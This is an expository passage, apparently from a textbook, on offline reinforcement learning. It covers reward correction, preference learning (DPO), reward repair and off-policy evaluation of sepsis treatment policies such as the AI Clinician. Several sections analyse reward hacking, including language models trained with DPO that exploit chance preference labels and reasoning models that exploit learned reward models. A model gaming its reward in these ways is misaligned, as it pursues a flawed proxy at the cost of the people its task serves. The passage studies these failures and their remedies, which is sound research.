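Γ(D) depends on the fixed dataset, so new labels can reduce only the second term. In the clinic's 1,000-day log, 90% of the records are waiting days, but the best policy spends 10% of its discounted time on treatment and 90% on well days. A random sample of 20 records might contain 18 waiting days, two well days and no treatment. With α = 1, the second term is 20 × √(0.1/1 + 0.9/3), or about 12.6. Labelling five treatment days and 15 well days instead reduces it to 5.4.

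### Choosing which records to label

The designer does not know the best policy in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate where it might go from the labels collected so far. Their method, Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE), repeats these steps:

1. Fit the pessimistic reward model, fill in the missing rewards and train a policy offline.
2. Take the records with the highest estimated values as temporary targets.
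3. For each unlabelled record, estimate how much the current policy would go on to visit features like those of the targets. Mix this score with the record's frequency in the log, in case the value estimates are wrong.
4. Multiply the result by σ² / (1 + σ²), and request a label for the record with the highest product.

In the example above, the last factor is 0.5 for a pair with no labels, 0.2 for a pair with three, and about 0.01 for a pair with 99. SURE therefore moves on to other areas once it has labelled a promising one thoroughly.

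In a small artificial problem that satisfied the theory's assumptions, SURE needed 12 labels out of 4,096 to reach 95% of the return available with every reward labelled, while random selection needed 132. The next table gives the share of states each method had to label to reach the same 95% in larger simulations, where the features also had to be learned.

| Task | SURE | Best alternative | Random selection |
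|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

These are small shares of very large logs. In the large maze, 0.15% is about 6,000 labels, which are easy to get from a simulator but a lot of work if a doctor has to review each one. SURE's advantage over random selection also depends on the target return. To reach 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of the log and random selection needed 0.36%.

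SURE can find places where the reward model is uncertain and a good policy might go, but it cannot find an error that every label shares. If the labels came from complaint counts, the model would become confident that a waiting day is worth 2. SURE also requires someone who can score a single step, which is difficult when, for example, the benefit of a treatment appears months later.

### Correcting the reward with demonstrations

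An expert may be able to perform a task well without being able to put a number on each step. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, use a few demonstrations to correct an existing proxy instead of discarding it. Their method, Reward Gap Minimization (RGM), adds a learned correction Δr to the proxy reward r̂ and solves two nested problems:

- **Lower level:** find the policy that maximises the average of r̂ + Δr, minus a penalty for departing from the log's occupancy.
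- **Upper level:** choose Δr so that this policy's occupancy is as close as possible to the expert's.

The "reward gap" is the remaining distance between the occupancies of the learned policy and the expert. RGM uses the expert in place of the best policy for the true reward, which is unknown. A classifier trained to distinguish expert records from the rest of the log estimates how much more common each state-action pair is in the demonstrations. The lower-level solution gives the corresponding ratio for the learned policy, so the algorithm can compare the two without running either policy.

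Suppose a doctor at the clinic with the complaint-based proxy demonstrates treating a patient immediately. The upper level then reduces the reward for waiting, or raises the rewards for treatment and well days, until the lower level selects treatment.

Li and colleagues tested RGM on 12 logs of simulated robots, with one expert trajectory for each task. They flipped the signs of either half or all of the rewards. The table gives the average of the 12 scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. Some averages differ slightly from the published ones.

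| Method | True rewards | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58 | 22 | 8 |
| IQL | 60 | 32 | 14 |
| CQL | 61 | 36 | 2 |
| RGM | 54 | 52 | 44 |

RGM was much less sensitive to the wrong rewards than the other methods, but it did slightly worse when the rewards were correct. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset it did much worse, scoring 60.3 with true rewards compared with 94.7 for IQL.

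The results with every sign flipped are less impressive compared with imitation of the log, which ignores rewards and averaged 39. On Hopper's medium log, RGM scored 54.6 with negated rewards, below the 91.5 that ATAC reached without an expert, though ATAC's version of the log contained no falls. Flipping half the signs is also an unusual error. If the flips are random, the average recorded reward is close to zero, so the test resembles heavy noise more than a proxy that consistently rewards one bad behaviour.

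RGM can find errors in the proxy reward that lead the policy away from the expert's behaviour. In a grid world, it removed a false penalty on the expert's path and kept the proxy's correct penalties for stepping into fire elsewhere. It cannot find a mistake that the expert also makes. If the demonstrating doctor habitually waits a week before treating, the upper level treats that delay as correct. One trajectory was enough in the robot tests because those simulators are deterministic, unlike the responses of patients and pupils.

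### Learning from pairwise preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to score or demonstrate either. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards. If two trajectories have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

When the reward model assigns two options equal reward, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

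Comparisons between trajectories of equal length depend only on the difference in total reward, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change them. A reward model trained only on such comparisons can therefore contain any constant offset, which, as shown earlier, can change the best policy in tasks that end.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It is popular for training language models, where the state is a prompt *x* and the action is a whole response *y*. The derivation starts from the behaviour-regularised solution given earlier, with a starting model π_ref in place of the behaviour policy and β as the strength of the penalty:

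π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a recorded choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. It needs no new responses, so it works on a fixed dataset.

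The policy may have to change a great deal to represent a modest preference. If raters choose one response over another 73% of the time and β is 0.1, the policy must raise the probability of that response relative to the other by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with 2.7 when β is 1.

### When one chance label misleads

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two errors that such methods can make by chance when some options appear in few comparisons. In Type I reward hacking, a poor option looks good by luck and the policy learns to choose it. In Type II, a good option looks bad by luck and the policy learns to avoid it, even if the starting model favoured it. Both errors come from too little data rather than from reward bias, so more comparisons of the rarely compared option would correct them.

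Their proof for Type I uses three options. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have true rewards of 0. Each of the N comparisons has a 1/N chance of being between A and C, and is otherwise between A and B.

The chance that exactly one comparison includes C is at least 1/e, or 37%. In that comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives C a 27% chance of winning. The chance that C appears only once in the log and wins is therefore at least 1 / (e × (1 + e)), or about 10%.

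DPO's objective then does not limit C's score, because every increase makes the one recorded choice more probable, whatever the value of β. In the construction, each option has a score between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so C's score rises to 1.

| | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
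| Best available policy | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% | 0.576 |
| After one misleading label | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 0.422 |

The loss is 0.154, and Rashidinejad and Tian state the result as a loss above 0.15 with a probability of at least 10%. The result holds for DPO and two of its variants at any penalty strength β, and for χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, if β is at most 1/3. For Type II, they prove a loss above 0.1 with the same minimum probability, even when training starts from the best available policy.

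Staying close to the starting model does not prevent the Type I failure. If the starting model chooses each option a third of the time, its KL divergence from the misled policy is 0.08, and its divergence from the best policy is 0.12. A penalty on this divergence would therefore favour the misled policy.

The main objection to the construction is that C becomes rarer as the dataset grows. The theorem holds for datasets of any size, but it uses a different problem for each size. If C appeared in a fixed 1% of comparisons, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 100 between A and C. A would win about 73 of them, and the misleading evidence would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that DPO can fail when some options are rarely compared, not that it fails however much data one collects. Language models have many such options, since most possible responses never appear in a comparison.

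Two other features look artificial but matter less. An oracle supplies the scores of A and B, so the method fails despite help that would be unavailable in real training. The cap on scores keeps even the best policy from choosing A more than 58% of the time, but it also limits the loss. Raising the cap to 5, with A at the new limit and B at zero, would increase the loss to about 0.49.

The result for χPO is consistent with its guarantee, which assumes that the compared responses came from the starting model. Rashidinejad and Tian consider this assumption restrictive because developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

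Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. C's single win gives it little support under such a reward. For Type II, they gradually change the labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons lose influence. The combined method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so these gains are also measured by a proxy.

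### Noisy labels and shared bias

Real preference labels contain many mistakes. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite realistic error rates of 5% to 38%, and earlier work in which performance fell significantly when 10% of labels were wrong. Their method learns a single representation of all the preferred trajectories and rewards new behaviour for resembling it. Because it does not fit individual comparisons, one wrong label has less influence.

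The experiments used offline control tasks with human preference labels, some of which were deliberately flipped. The method's returns stayed stable with up to 20% of the labels flipped, while competing methods lost as much as 73% on some datasets. With 40% flipped, every method got worse.

These tests cover random mistakes, which are easier to handle than a shared bias. Under a Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer an answer that is truly better by 1 point 73% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the share drops to 62%, and a model fitted to many labels estimates the difference as 0.47, which is too small but has the right sign. If instead every rater overvalues confident writing by 2 points and the worse answer is the confident one, raters prefer the worse answer 73% of the time, and the fitted model estimates a difference of 1 in the wrong direction. The raters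 agree with one another as often as they would without the bias, so checking agreement would not reveal it.

Learned reward models also have the problem described earlier, where a low average error on the data hides a large loss when the model is used. Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The training method may make it worse. Hong, Lee and colleagues report in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss are prone to over-optimisation and generalise poorly to unseen inputs.

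A cautious offline stage may make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models offline with DPO at several values of β, then continued training them online against a learned reward. A higher β, which should keep the model closer to its starting point, led to more damage from reward hacking in all three conditions they tested. They attribute this to less varied responses after the offline stage. The responses stayed in a narrow part of the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them more, and online training exploited this uncertainty faster.

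Damage rose with every increase in β (rank correlation 1.0), but the correlation does not measure by how much. The finding concerns what happens once a model starts collecting new responses. It weakens the case for treating conservative training as a safe first step, but does not show that such training harms a policy deployed straight from a fixed log.

### Repairing a proxy by comparing policies

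If designers can run a policy, they can ask people about the behaviour that the proxy reward encourages. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces preference-based reward repair, which does this in rounds. Each round, the designer trains a policy on the current proxy, then runs that policy and a reference policy, such as an older controller. People compare trajectories from the two, and the algorithm fits a correction *g* and adds it to the original proxy for the next round.

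Its training loss has three parts:

The correction g is added to the proxy reward r̂ and trained with a loss that has three terms. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss of r̂ + g. The second is λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the trajectory pairs where the proxy agreed with the rater. The third is λ₂ times the average of g(preferred trajectory)² over the pairs where it disagreed.

The λ₁ term keeps the reward unchanged where the proxy ranked the pair correctly. Where the proxy and the rater disagree, the λ₂ term favors lowering the reward for the rejected run over raising it for the preferred one. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a run in which a car blocks the ramp and 6 to a run in which it merges, and the rater prefers merging. Adding 5 to the merging run or subtracting 5 from the blocking run would give the right order. The penalty is 25 × λ₂ for the first change and zero for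 the second, so the algorithm lowers the reward for blocking. This avoids raising the reward for everything the reference policy did, including its mistakes. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the correction can still raise a reward that was too low.

The experiments used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators described earlier, and a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes but can make them all look watered by standing at a sprinkler. By the end, reward repair matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, including learning a reward from preferences alone and using Laidlaw and colleagues' measures to penalise departures from the reference policy. After two rounds, it was well ahead in every simulator except traffic. It also worked with a random reference policy, perhaps because even random behaviour provides a contrast to an exploit.

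However, each result averages only three training runs, and the preferences came from a formula that used the true reward. Real raters who judge a traffic plan by average speed would approve of blocking the ramp, so the algorithm would detect no error to repair. In the glucose simulator, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the true reward fall, so some exploitable error remained.

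The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, comparisons of every trajectory that either policy can produce, and raters who judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The experiments instead used noisy preferences based on total reward. The guarantee is also very weak if the reference policy is random.

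Reward repair requires running each new policy, including the early ones that exploit the proxy, so it is not fully offline. Running these policies is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients. Comparing only recorded trajectories would miss exploits stitched together from parts of several trajectories, such as the endless quiz in the tutoring example. A designer could show raters a trajectory simulated from the log, but this would work less well for exploits that depend on actions that rarely appear in the log.

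### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach uses disagreement as a warning that a reward may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* trains several Q-functions and collects several people's reward estimates for each action. It then scores an action as

μ / (1 + λ × (α × σ_m + β × σ_h)),

where μ is the average Q-value, σ_m is the standard deviation across the Q-functions, and σ_h is the standard deviation across the people. The weights α and β are both 0.5 in the experiments, and λ sets the overall strength.

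This discounting assumes that the proxy's error tends to be larger where disagreement is greater. A shared bias breaks that assumption. Suppose λ is 2 and the Q-functions agree exactly. An action with a true value of 6, about which people disagree with a standard deviation of 1, scores 6 / 2 = 3. A harmful action that everyone wrongly values at 8 still scores 8, so discounting widens its lead from 2 to 5.

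The paper proves that the formula also has a limitation: uncertainty lowers an action's score only when its value is positive. When values are negative, uncertainty raises the score, so an uncertain action with a value of −6 scores −3 and ranks above a reliable one with a value of −4. In tasks that never end, a designer could add a constant to make all values positive, but the choice of constant would affect the strength of the discount.

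The main tests used grid worlds with "trap" squares that gave a proxy reward but reduced the true reward. In the largest grid, DQN, a standard online algorithm, visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the discounted agent visited them 274 times. CQL visited them about 4,367 times, which fits the earlier argument that pessimism does not stop an exploit that appears often in the data.

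The comparison favours discounting, however, because the "people" were three simulated annotators, one of whom gave erratic rewards at the traps, so they disagreed exactly where the proxy was wrong. The annotators do not explain the whole effect, since a version that used only the disagreement between Q-functions still reduced trap visits in the smallest grid from about 16 to 4. The full method almost eliminated trap visits in that grid but still did not do the task well. Its average true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary Q-learning. All these agents collected their own data, and the paper does not test discounting on a fixed log.

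## Evaluating a policy before use: the sepsis studies

Even if a designer has carefully corrected the reward, someone must decide whether the learned policy is good enough to use. Testing it on patients would defeat the purpose of learning offline. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records that another policy produced to estimate how the new one would perform. Researchers have applied it to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and have argued for years about whether to believe the results.

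### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reuses the recorded outcomes but gives some patients more weight than others, so that the log resembles what the new policy would have produced. For N patient histories, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Gₙ, where wₙ = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t).

Gₙ is the discounted total reward in history *n*. The weight wₙ is the product, over all decisions in the history, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. Suppose doctors treat 20% of patients and the new policy would treat everyone. Treated patients then have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and untreated patients a weight of 0. If 20 of 100 patients were treated and 12 of those recovered, the estimate is (1/100) × 5 × 12 = 0.6, which is the recovery rate among treated patients.

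The estimate is right on average if the behaviour probabilities are correct, the doctors sometimes take every action the new policy would take, and the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. An influence missing from the state is called a confounder. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives severity of illness as an example. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that ignores severity can make treatment appear to cause deaths.

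The error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose doctors choose the new policy's action with probability *p* at each of H independent steps. A patient's history matches the policy at every step with probability p^H, and it then gets a weight of 1/p^H. All other histories get a weight of zero. The variance of the weights is 1/p^H − 1, so each extra step multiplies the number of patients needed for the same precision by about 1/p. The table assumes 3,855 patients and an average reward of zero, with +100 for survival and −100 for death.

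| Decisions | Matching patients, p = 0.8 | Standard error | Matching patients, p = 0.5 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,263 | 2.8 | 120 | 9.1 |
| 13 | 212 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 146 |
| 20 | 44 | 15 | 0.004 | 1,649 |

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test set, with an average of 13 decisions each. Under their learned policy, an average of only 25 patients had a weight above zero. At a death rate of about 21%, the standard error for a sample of 25 is 8 percentage points. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

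Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns and greatly reduces its variance, but introduces a bias in small samples. If only one patient has a weight above zero, the estimate is that patient's outcome. Another variant weights each reward only by the decisions before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout treatment, but not when the only reward is survival at the end.

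The doctors' probabilities must also be estimated with a model, which can be wrong. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) describe an evaluation of policies for ordering blood tests. A policy that ordered each test at random 1% of the time appeared to yield more information than the doctors, who ordered more tests. Riachi and colleagues suspect that the model of the doctors' behaviour was at fault. Tests were so rare in the data that the model could have predicted a low probability of ordering one in every state.

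### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation, the variant of fitted Q-iteration that estimates the value of a fixed policy, avoids the product of ratios. It averages the estimated values of the actions that the new policy would take in the patients' first recorded states. With good coverage and a function class that satisfies Bellman completeness, its error grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the effective horizon. Without them, the regression extrapolates where data are missing, and its estimates look precise because the resulting bias doesn't show up as scatter. Training several copies from different random starting points reveals only the variation due to training.

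Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance sampling. They start from the model's prediction and correct it with weighted prediction errors. Suppose a model predicts a recovery rate of 70% under treatment, the true rate is 60%, and doctors treat half their patients. For an untreated patient, the estimate is the prediction, 0.7. For a treated patient, the method adds twice the prediction error, giving 1.3 if the patient recovers and −0.7 otherwise. The average over all patients is 0.6, so the correction has removed the model's error. The variance of the correction grows exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in importance sampling, and limiting that variance brings back some of the model's bias.

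All these methods assume the reward column is correct. In the clinic with the complaint-based proxy, they would all overvalue the policy of always waiting, and more records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Agreement between estimators is therefore not evidence that the proxy is sound.

The remedy is to evaluate a policy with the true reward where the records contain it, even if the policy was trained on a different one. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) does this for sepsis. It covers 16,912 intensive care stays and trains policies with conservative Q-learning, some of them on a shaped reward. It then evaluates the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, using a reward that depends only on survival, so that a policy gets no credit for collecting the shaping bonus.

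### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from patient records. Its system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. Doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give.

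The researchers developed the policy on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour windows and grouped the windows into 750 states by patient similarity. Each of the two treatments had five options, no dose or one of four dose ranges, which gave 25 actions. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99.

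With so few states, they could estimate the transition probabilities by counting. They excluded transitions with fewer than five records, then computed the best policy for the resulting model. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients and evaluated each policy by weighted importance sampling on held-out patients. They kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

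In the 128 test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

Relating a policy's estimated value to mortality makes the estimate easier to judge. If a share *m* of patients die and the reward arrives after T steps, the value is about γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m), where γ is the discount factor. Gottesman and colleagues used this formula to reject one of their own estimates. A model of the environment had valued their learned policy at 70, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, even a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50.

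The same conversion casts doubt on the AI Clinician's result. A complete 72-hour record has 18 windows, and discounting over 17 steps reduces the reward for survival from 100 to 84.3. A value of 84.5 therefore implies almost no deaths among patients with complete records. Shorter stays allow a higher value, but even without discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, half the 16.4% in the test hospitals. It would be extraordinary for better doses of two treatments to save that many lives in a field where new treatments had repeatedly failed. The high value more likely comes from a few favourable histories with large weights.

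The researchers had tried to include more patients in the estimate by softening the policy, so that it took its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the others. This gives every patient a weight above zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over 24 actions, the preferred action is about 2,400 times as probable as any other. A single treatment decision that differs from the policy's preferred action can therefore leave a patient with almost no influence on the estimate.

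The test hospitals also had no 90-day outcomes, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead. At the Boston hospital, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so about two in five of the deaths came after discharge. A reward based on hospital deaths has too narrow a scope, and a policy could increase its reward by discharging dying patients sooner.

### Rewards that depend on the treatment

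Survival is a reward that arrives once per patient, which makes learning slow. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added smaller rewards along the way. They trained a neural network on 17,898 patients, with a reward of +15 for leaving intensive care alive and −15 for dying there. In each earlier window, the reward was the sum of three terms:

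- −0.125 times the change in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure
- −2 times tanh(change in lactate), where lactate is a blood marker of poor oxygen supply and tanh limits the term to between −2 and 2
- −0.025 if the SOFA score stayed the same and was above zero.

The SOFA score partly reflects treatment. The standard table, which Vincent and colleagues published in 1996, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. For the heart and circulation, a mean blood pressure of at least 70 mmHg scores 0 and a lower one scores 1. Higher scores depend on the drugs the patient receives. Norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor in septic shock, scores 3 at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 above that. A doctor who starts the drug therefore raises the score, even if blood pressure returns to normal.

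The next table shows the penalty for this under the SOFA-change term. The last column gives the increase in the chance of survival that would offset the penalty without discounting. It equals the penalty divided by 30, the difference in reward between surviving and dying.

| Decision | Change in score | Penalty | Offsetting gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a low dose, pressure below 70 | 1 to 3 | 0.250 | 0.8 points |
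| Start a high dose, pressure below 70 | 1 to 4 | 0.375 | 1.3 points |
| Start a low dose, pressure at least 70 | 0 to 3 | 0.375 | 1.3 points |
| Raise a low dose to a high one | 3 to 4 | 0.125 | 0.4 points |

The penalties are small compared with 15, as Raghu and colleagues intended. But a single four-hour decision may change a patient's chance of survival by less than a percentage point, in which case the penalty can determine whether the policy recommends the drug.

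Stopping the drug returns the points, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the net penalty for a low dose given for 24 hours and then stopped is only about 0.015. But the full penalty remains if the patient is still on the drug when the record ends, which in Raghu and colleagues' data is 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. The reward therefore favours policies that stop vasopressors before then, whether or not the patient is ready.

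The lactate term can cause a larger error. Epinephrine, another vasopressor, raises lactate through its effect on metabolism, even when oxygen supply is adequate. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, as much as a 5-point fall in the chance of survival would.

Potential-based shaping would remove both problems, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even if the SOFA score counts the drugs. The designer could use −0.125 times the score as the potential and set it to zero at the end of every record. The lactate term could also become a potential, but the designer would have to remove the penalty for an unchanged score.

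If a table puts a window's measurements and doses in the same row, the rise in SOFA appears in the row where the drug starts, and the formula penalizes the previous decision for it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) avoids this by pairing measurements taken up to each time point with the treatment given in the next interval.

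Riachi and colleagues describe another intermediate reward, from Peng and colleagues (2018). A model predicts each patient's probability of death, f, from current measurements, and the policy earns a reward when the log-odds of death, log[f / (1 − f)], go down. This reward targets survival more directly than SOFA does, but the model learned from patients whom doctors went on to treat, so f is the risk of death under the doctors' care. The same measurements may carry a different risk under a different policy.

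Suppose doctors treat very low blood pressure at once, and 10% of those patients die. They often overlook moderately low pressure, and 15% of those patients die. A model fitted to these records predicts a lower risk of death for very low pressure, so a policy earns a reward of 0.46 when a patient's pressure drops from moderately to very low. If the policy then withholds the treatment that kept deaths down to 10%, many more of these patients will die. The reward is also not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

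### Why withholding treatment can score well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a warning in the AI Clinician's own results, where a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating appeared to beat every other policy, including the learned one, under one of their weighted estimators.

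This result arises because a policy of never treating gives zero probability to any dose, so only untreated patients keep a weight above zero, and they were the healthiest. Suppose 70% of patients have mild sepsis, receive no treatment and die 5% of the time, while 30% have severe sepsis, always receive treatment and die 50% of the time. The doctors' mortality is 18.5%, but the estimate for never treating is 5%. If doctors had left one in 20 severe patients untreated, each of those patients would have had a weight of 20, and together they would have represented the whole severe group. Without any such patients, reweighting can't account for that group. The correction also fails if the recorded state doesn't distinguish severe patients from mild ones.

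Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the estimate for never treating covered only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit from this effect, since it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the problem, but Jeter and colleagues' objection is broader, because a policy can benefit without withholding treatment. When the AI Clinician disagrees with the doctors about a very sick patient who then dies, that death hardly affects the policy's estimate but counts fully in the doctors'.

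Two further arguments in the reply are weaker than they look. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That may be enough to judge one decision, but if doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 would receive it twice in a row. They also showed that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% when simulating the doctors' policy, compared with an actual 22.5%. This tests the model on the policy that produced the data, where it should be most accurate, and not on the new policy.

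Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Clinician and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Their version used 5,366 patients and one-hour windows, so the example is weak evidence about the original policy, as the reply pointed out. Their criticism of four-hour windows does apply to the original. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one window, the record may show a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug. An algorithm could learn from such records that vasopressors benefit patients with normal pressure.

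A bias toward withholding treatment can also arise during training, before anyone evaluates the policy. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the recorded value of treatment is low. Because of the thin-data failure described earlier, the algorithm can't learn that withholding treatment is worse, since the log has almost no untreated patients who were this sick.

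Missing information can push a policy in the opposite direction. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) combined a model of the heart and blood vessels with reinforcement learning, and reused Raghu and colleagues' SOFA-based reward. Its policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave vasopressors to only about 40% of such patients, and to far fewer in the last ten hours.

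The researchers do not conclude that the doctors were wrong. Families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include those decisions. In the log, these patients die soon after doctors stop the drug, so continuing it looks better than it is. The reward adds a separate error by scoring a death after such a decision the same as a preventable one. Nanayakkara and colleagues got similar results with another algorithm and several ways of combining models, as one would expect if the fault lies in the data. Komorowski and colleagues had reduced this problem by excluding patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors.

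Plots of mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses can be just as misleading. Both Raghu and colleagues and the AI Clinician team showed that mortality was lowest when the two doses were close. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a random policy and a policy of never treating, and got similar U-shaped curves. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned, random and no-treatment policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the dose ranges are so low that nearly any recommendation is close to zero on the plot's scale.

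### Later studies

*Position* (2024), the largest test of these methods, suggests that the difficulties are general. In more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and with the definition of states and rewards, and random policies sometimes beat learned ones. Gottesman and colleagues had seen similar instability on a small scale. When they grouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

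A narrower study in *JAMA* (2025) examined when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on norepinephrine. According to *OVISS*, a review of the study on the critical care website The Bottom Line, the researchers screened 499,596 admissions in four datasets and included 14,453 patients, 3,608 of them for training. The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule, and the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as it recommended.

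A single decision about starting a drug is much easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 options every four hours, because the rule and the doctors have fewer chances to disagree. The data also came from a range of hospitals, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain the result. But the comparison between patients whose doctors did and did not follow the rule has the same weakness as the U-shaped plots, except where the researchers could adjust for severity. Moving from 31% to 87% is also a large departure from practice, so the finding is a good reason to run a randomised trial before adopting the rule.

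*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from preferences based on clinical notes, which can describe aspects of recovery that SOFA misses. To test whether the reward carries over to another hospital, the researchers used the records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Those records lacked several variables, so the researchers first trained a reduced version of the reward. They then checked whether patients with higher total rewards had better outcomes, including lower mortality and less treatment.

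Such a correlation is necessary but not sufficient. It describes patients under the doctors' care, and earlier examples showed that it may not hold under a new policy. The researchers also trained new policies on the Amsterdam data, so the test evaluates the reward and the training method, not whether a policy learned in one hospital works in another. Because clinicians write the notes, the learned reward may also reflect their mistaken beliefs about what helps.

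Prospective tests would provide much stronger evidence. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues said the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for such tests before any clinical use. ClinicalTrials.gov lists two prospective trials of the system, NCT05287477 and NCT05748301.

### A checklist before clinical use

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the evaluation actually used, and whether the policy will behave as intended. The sepsis studies suggest four practical checks.

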